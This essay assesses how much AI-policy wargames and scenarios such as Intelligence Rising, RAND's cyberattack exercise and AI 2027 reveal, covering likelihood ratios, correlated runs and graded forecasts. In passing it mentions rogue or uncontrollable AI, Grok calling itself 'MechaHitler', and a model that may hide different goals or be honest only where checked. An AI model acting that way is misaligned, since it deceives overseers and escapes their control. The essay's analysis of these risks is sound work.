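Even if players decided exactly as the real governments and companies would, people might learn nothing new from the game, because its rules may largely determine the outcome. For example, the designers may have written rules under which almost any group of players would end up in a war between the United States and China. If so, a war in every run would not be strong evidence that an AI race would lead to one.

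A result is informative to the extent that it should change a reasonable person's beliefs or decisions. For beliefs, the usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying a person's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the result. A result therefore supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false.

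Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that a real AI race would probably end in armed conflict. Suppose also that games end in conflict 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One game that ends in conflict should raise the person's belief to 75%, because that outcome is three times as probable if the claim is true. A peaceful game should lower it to 12.5%, because peace is seven times as probable if the claim is false. But if the rules produce conflict in 90% of games whether or not the claim is true, neither outcome is evidence about the claim, and the person should stay at 50%.

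Nobody knows the true percentages, and people who disagree about AI will often disagree about these too. Someone who trusts the game might accept 90% and 30%, and end up at 75%. A sceptic who thinks the rules made conflict almost inevitable would use 90% for both and stay at 50%. They now disagree, even though both started at 50%, watched the same game and reasoned correctly.

An organiser can check for this problem before anyone plays by asking each participant to write down how likely a given ending is if their own view is right, and how likely it is if their opponent's view is right. If a supporter and an opponent of the training limit both expect secret cheating in 90% of games whichever view is right, a game that ends in cheating can't help them decide between the two views. The organiser should then change the game or choose a different question.

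A change in belief also matters less if it wouldn't affect what anyone does. A government that would fund inspectors at any probability of conflict above 20% should fund them at 50% and at 75%. Only the peaceful game, which lowers the probability to 12.5%, could change its decision.

### Premises that decide the result

In Intelligence Rising, AI advances faster than the designers' own median estimates, so the failure of the game's governments to keep up applies to a world of fast progress. Suppose governments lose control in 90% of games at that pace and would lose it in 40% at a slower one. A reader who thinks the fast pace has a 30% chance of happening should put the overall probability at 55% (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40). Using the game's 90% would ignore the 70% chance that progress is slower.

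A premise can also become more believable with time, as the designers found with the game's fast pace. If the reader raises the chance of fast progress from 30% to 70%, the overall probability becomes 75%. The old games are then more informative about the real world, even though nobody has replayed them.

In other exercises, the starting point or the briefing determines much of the outcome. The cautious Chinese government in the AI Futures game had only about nine months to get a treaty. RAND's cyberattack exercise ended with a rogue AI in all four runs because that ending was scripted. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the danger might be so large, and they don't present the ending as a forecast.

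Organisers could make several results more informative by changing the feature that produces them in some runs:

| Result | Feature that makes it likely | Change to try in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind AI companies (Intelligence Rising) | Fast progress, with companies racing ahead unless governments act first | Halve the speed of research |
| No team delays deployment (Intelligence Rising) | A team can't win by waiting, and there is no later turn | Add turns and let restraint count as a win |
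| A cautious China can't get a treaty (AI Futures) | A start about nine months before superintelligence | Start several years earlier |
| Officials want to work with China (RAND) | A briefing that confirms the AI acted alone | Leave some evidence pointing to China |

A game with a biased premise may still be useful for comparisons. Suppose conflict occurs in 90% of games without treaty inspections and in 60% of games with them. Both figures may be too high, but the difference is some evidence that inspections help, provided the bias affects both versions about equally. If the rules are so harsh that 99% of games end in conflict with or without inspections, the comparison is uninformative too, because inspections have almost no room to make a difference.

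### How much 43 games are worth

No team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns. If each game independently had a probability *p* of such a delay, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^43. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of delay.

But the games weren't independent. Three people facilitated them, all similar in age, gender and academic affiliation according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Groups of players mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, often in circles already interested in AI risk. If the 43 games were similar enough to provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the upper limit would be about 26%, which just allows for a delay in one game out of four.

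Games need to resemble each other only slightly to lose this much information. If *r* is the correlation between any two games, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always turn out the same, then *n* games provide roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.08 reduces 43 games to about ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and the formula is only a rough guide for an event that never happened. But it shows why repetition has limited value, since with the same correlation even a thousand games would be equivalent to only about 12 independent ones.

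Ten games run by an unrelated team could therefore add about as much information as all 43 did. A hundred more runs by the original facilitators, with the same sort of players, would mostly show more precisely how those players behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run such games, and to compare the lessons across countries.

Both upper limits also assume that a team faced the choice in every game, but some games ended before anyone had the technology, and some teams paused before reaching it. If only 30 independent games reached the choice, the upper limit would rise from 7% to about 10%. All these figures apply only to how often players delay under these rules. If the rules would stop even a very cautious company from waiting, the likelihood ratio for a claim about real companies stays close to 1 however many games are played.

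### Stories that fit any outcome

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each. Whatever happens by 2030, a reader will probably find a passage that matches it. A match would be about as likely whether or not the authors understood AI well, so it would be weak evidence of their foresight.

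The same problem affects sets whose stories are very different. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. Whether progress stalls or accelerates, one of them will look prescient. CFG left out a future with powerful open-weight models and little misuse, but even that future wouldn't prove the set wrong, because CFG never called it unlikely.

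Both organisations want policy-makers to test policies against a range of futures, and a wide range helps with that, so neither is doing anything improper. GO-Science also left new British policy out of its stories so that officials could try their own. It would be a mistake, however, to point afterwards to the scenario that came closest and claim that the set predicted events.

Individual sentences can be too vague as well. "Governments struggle to keep up with AI" would have been safe to write in any year since ChatGPT's release. "At the end of 2028, no government can test a leading model without its developer's help" could turn out to be false, so it is more informative if it comes true. Workshops that need everyone's consent may drift towards vague sentences because they give participants little to object to.

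### Why detail is persuasive

Each event added to a scenario makes it more specific but less likely. A scenario might have a company automate its research, hide this from the public, and lose the model to Chinese hackers. Washington then finds out and nationalises the company, China blockades Taiwan, and the two governments open talks and sign a treaty. If each of these eight steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 17% chance (0.8^8). A reader who finds every step believable may well think the whole story is likely.

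In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an extreme form of this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. "China blockades Taiwan because it is losing the AI race" can't be more likely than "China blockades Taiwan", since every blockade that fits the first description also fits the second. But it may sound more likely because it supplies a motive.

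Writing or imagining a story can also make it seem more likely. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, warns that authors may overestimate the chance of a scenario they have worked out in detail because it is easier to imagine than the ones they never wrote. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. Players who spend four hours playing through one scenario may be at least as prone to this error as the person who wrote it.

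The AI Futures Project also points out that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about, since it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It recommends footnotes and supplementary material, and it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions.

Readers can protect themselves by checking how much of a scenario a policy depends on. If inspectors would be worth having as soon as a company automates its research and hides the fact, the case for them depends on only two of the eight steps, which together have a 64% chance. They could still be a good idea even if China never blockades Taiwan. But the government would need a plan for running the treaty only if all eight steps happened.

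### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes enough dates and numbers for its predictions to be checked against events. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its own predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

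| Measure | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other top American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends partly on how the graders combined their results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The graders thought computing power mattered less than what AI systems can do with it, so they averaged within categories first and then across them. This method gave between 58% and 66%, while counting all the predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The graders at least chose the method that made their scenario look worse, and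 they published their spreadsheet so that others could combine the results differently.

A critic and a supporter of *AI 2027* could each accurately quote a different grade for one of the measures. METR estimates the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, counting only runs that matched the scenario's dates. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error.

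The AI Futures Project also gave itself a poor grade for its prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research. It had thought the speed-up was already substantial in early 2025. Then METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the project said its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year. The low grade therefore reflects a starting estimate that was too high as well as slow progress.

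In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed on the coding test. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only 84%, just short of the prediction. The forecast was still too high, since the best model scored ten points below that, but the faulty tests make the size of the miss harder to interpret.

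Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project rechecked the predictions and estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. During 2025 the group had shifted its forecasts to later dates, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again.

#### What the grades leave out

Some predictions were too easy to earn much credit. The authors concede that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Others were too unclear to grade. The scenario predicted that AI systems in normal use would no longer behave as alarmingly as a few had in 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly on its own, and the graders couldn't decide whether this counted. They also couldn't tell whether any training run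 had been much larger than GPT-4.5's, because companies don't publish the figures.

The most disputed parts of *AI 2027* come later in the story. Its two endings share the same 2025, so events that year can't favour either one. The revenue figure is also weak evidence about superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to take over the world and someone who expects it to remain a very profitable office tool could both have predicted $20 billion. If they would have given that figure the same probability, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. The task lengths are more useful evidence, because a sceptic would have been more likely to expect them to level off.

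One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can yet grade claims about alignment as strictly as test scores or revenue. A model that behaves well may share its developer's goals, or it may have different goals and not yet have had a good opportunity to act on them. The same difficulty appears in *AI 2027* itself, where researchers wonder whether their model is honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can check.

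### When the dates have passed

The graders also used the 65% figure to move the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, take-off runs through 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later on, and adjusting for this moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

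Pushing back a scenario's dates is reasonable if events are happening in the predicted order but more slowly. It can also protect the scenario from ever being wrong, because a supporter can always say that the next stage is taking longer. The AI Futures Project's method includes a check on whether the world is "veering off in a different direction entirely". To make that check strict, the project would need to say beforehand what a different direction would look like. For example, it might commit to abandoning the scenario if AI systems wrote nearly all of a company's code for two years and the company's research hardly sped up.

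Other exercises go out of date less visibly. RAND set the first turn of its cyberattack exercise in late 2025 or early 2026. That period has passed, but governments still need to know what to do when they haven't yet identified an attacker, so most of the exercise remains usable with a new date. GO-Science replaced a set of scenarios from 2023 to account for later developments. An old scenario can mislead readers who assume its opening facts are still true, even if all its imagined events are still possible.

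Old runs can also become less informative. Before ChatGPT came out, players of Intelligence Rising usually spent the first turns on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Later players knew more about AI risk and spent more time on races and treaties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pool the games from 2020 to 2024, which makes sense for finding recurring themes but would be less suitable for estimating how today's officials would open a game.

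### When a single run is enough

Much of this criticism applies to claims about what would happen, or how often. Organisers who use scenarios for other purposes may not need these probabilities.

A single run can reveal an option or a problem that nobody had considered. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, participants wanted to switch off the most dangerous robots, drones and vehicles without stopping all of them. They realised that this would require knowing which machines were in use, building switches that a hacked machine couldn't override, and getting manufacturers to cooperate, including some abroad. An official can check whether the government has a list of the machines in use without having an opinion on how likely a robot insurgency is. Supporting a finding like this requires evidence that the problem is real and that nobody was already dealing with it.

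More runs help with this purpose only while they keep adding ideas. If one group in five would think of a particular option, four independent groups have a 59% chance of finding it, and ten have an 89% chance. But if only an electrician would think of it and every group consists of diplomats, the chance stays at zero. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad range of participants largely for this reason. They are waiting to look for trends until they have enough runs of the same scenario. An organiser whose last few groups produced nothing new should invite different people before concluding that the list of options is complete.

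#### Breaking a policy proposal

The AI Futures Project uses scenarios to find weaknesses in policies, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone who proposes a policy has to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether any government or company has a reason to act differently. Someone who proposes to "beat China" to AGI, for example, has to explain what the United States would do with its lead. If the lead lasts a year, the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access to its AI, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up.

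The group found a flaw in its own plans this way. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before AI can outperform the best human programmers, it realised that the two governments would struggle to verify the agreement because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. The group added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and this changed what it thought governments should do first.

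The AI Futures Project also tried the method on legal liability for AI companies. In its example, an American company is using an AI it may not be able to control, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it carries on, and it loses the race if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't help much with either problem. A supporter of liability could reply that the law is meant to prevent ordinary misuse, or to be one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but would still like to see a story in which the law makes a difference, and to know how much its author had to contrive the plot to produce that result.

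One plausible story in which a policy fails can refute the claim that it works in every future, though it doesn't show that the policy usually fails. The story's author has to argue for each step well enough that the policy's supporters find it hard to dismiss. A story in which the policy survives proves much less, because the author may have overlooked a better attack or assumed convenient behaviour. One reader of the post objected that governments often act against their own interests, and gave American tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project allows for this, but wants authors to explain why an actor would behave that way.

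The group has since published a whole scenario of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a way to delay superintelligence. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policy-makers are to adopt it. A story in which a plan works assumes that someone adopts it, so any estimate of that likelihood has to come from other evidence.

#### Training the participants

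A game can also be worthwhile because the players learn something, even if outsiders learn nothing from their decisions. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that players sometimes changed their beliefs a great deal. Many became less confident about how AI would develop, paid more attention to cybersecurity, and saw how easily other people's plans could upset their own.

These are the impressions of people who designed the game and talked to players during it or just afterwards, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out. They also mention a separate study of players, based on surveys and interviews, which the preprint version of their paper attributes to Mani and colleagues as forthcoming. A convincing study would test players before the game, soon after it and again some months later. It would also need a comparison group that spent the same four hours on a lecture or discussion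 of the same material, since people may learn just as much that way.

A change in players' beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they have learned something, however. If the rules produce conflict in 90% of games whether or not a real race would, a player who arrives thinking conflict is 50% likely and leaves thinking it is 75% likely has become more confident without good reason. Since the game is partly meant to make the risks of AI feel more plausible, a survey could record this player as a success.

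It would be better to measure things that have a right answer or that officials could use. Evaluators could test whether players can explain what would happen to AI companies if Taiwan stopped exporting chips. They could also test whether officials who have played respond faster in a surprise drill or write a treaty clause that is harder to evade. Improvement on any of these would be good evidence that the game trained its players, even if no future crisis resembles it.

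It can be hard to decide what players should learn. Players often refused to believe that one company could become rich enough to control the future, which the facilitators give as an example of a misconception. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this refusal partly reflects a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the 18th century. They also concede that the players may have been realistic about markets. Until someone determines which explanation is right, facilitators can't count it as an improvement if a course persuades players to drop this objection.
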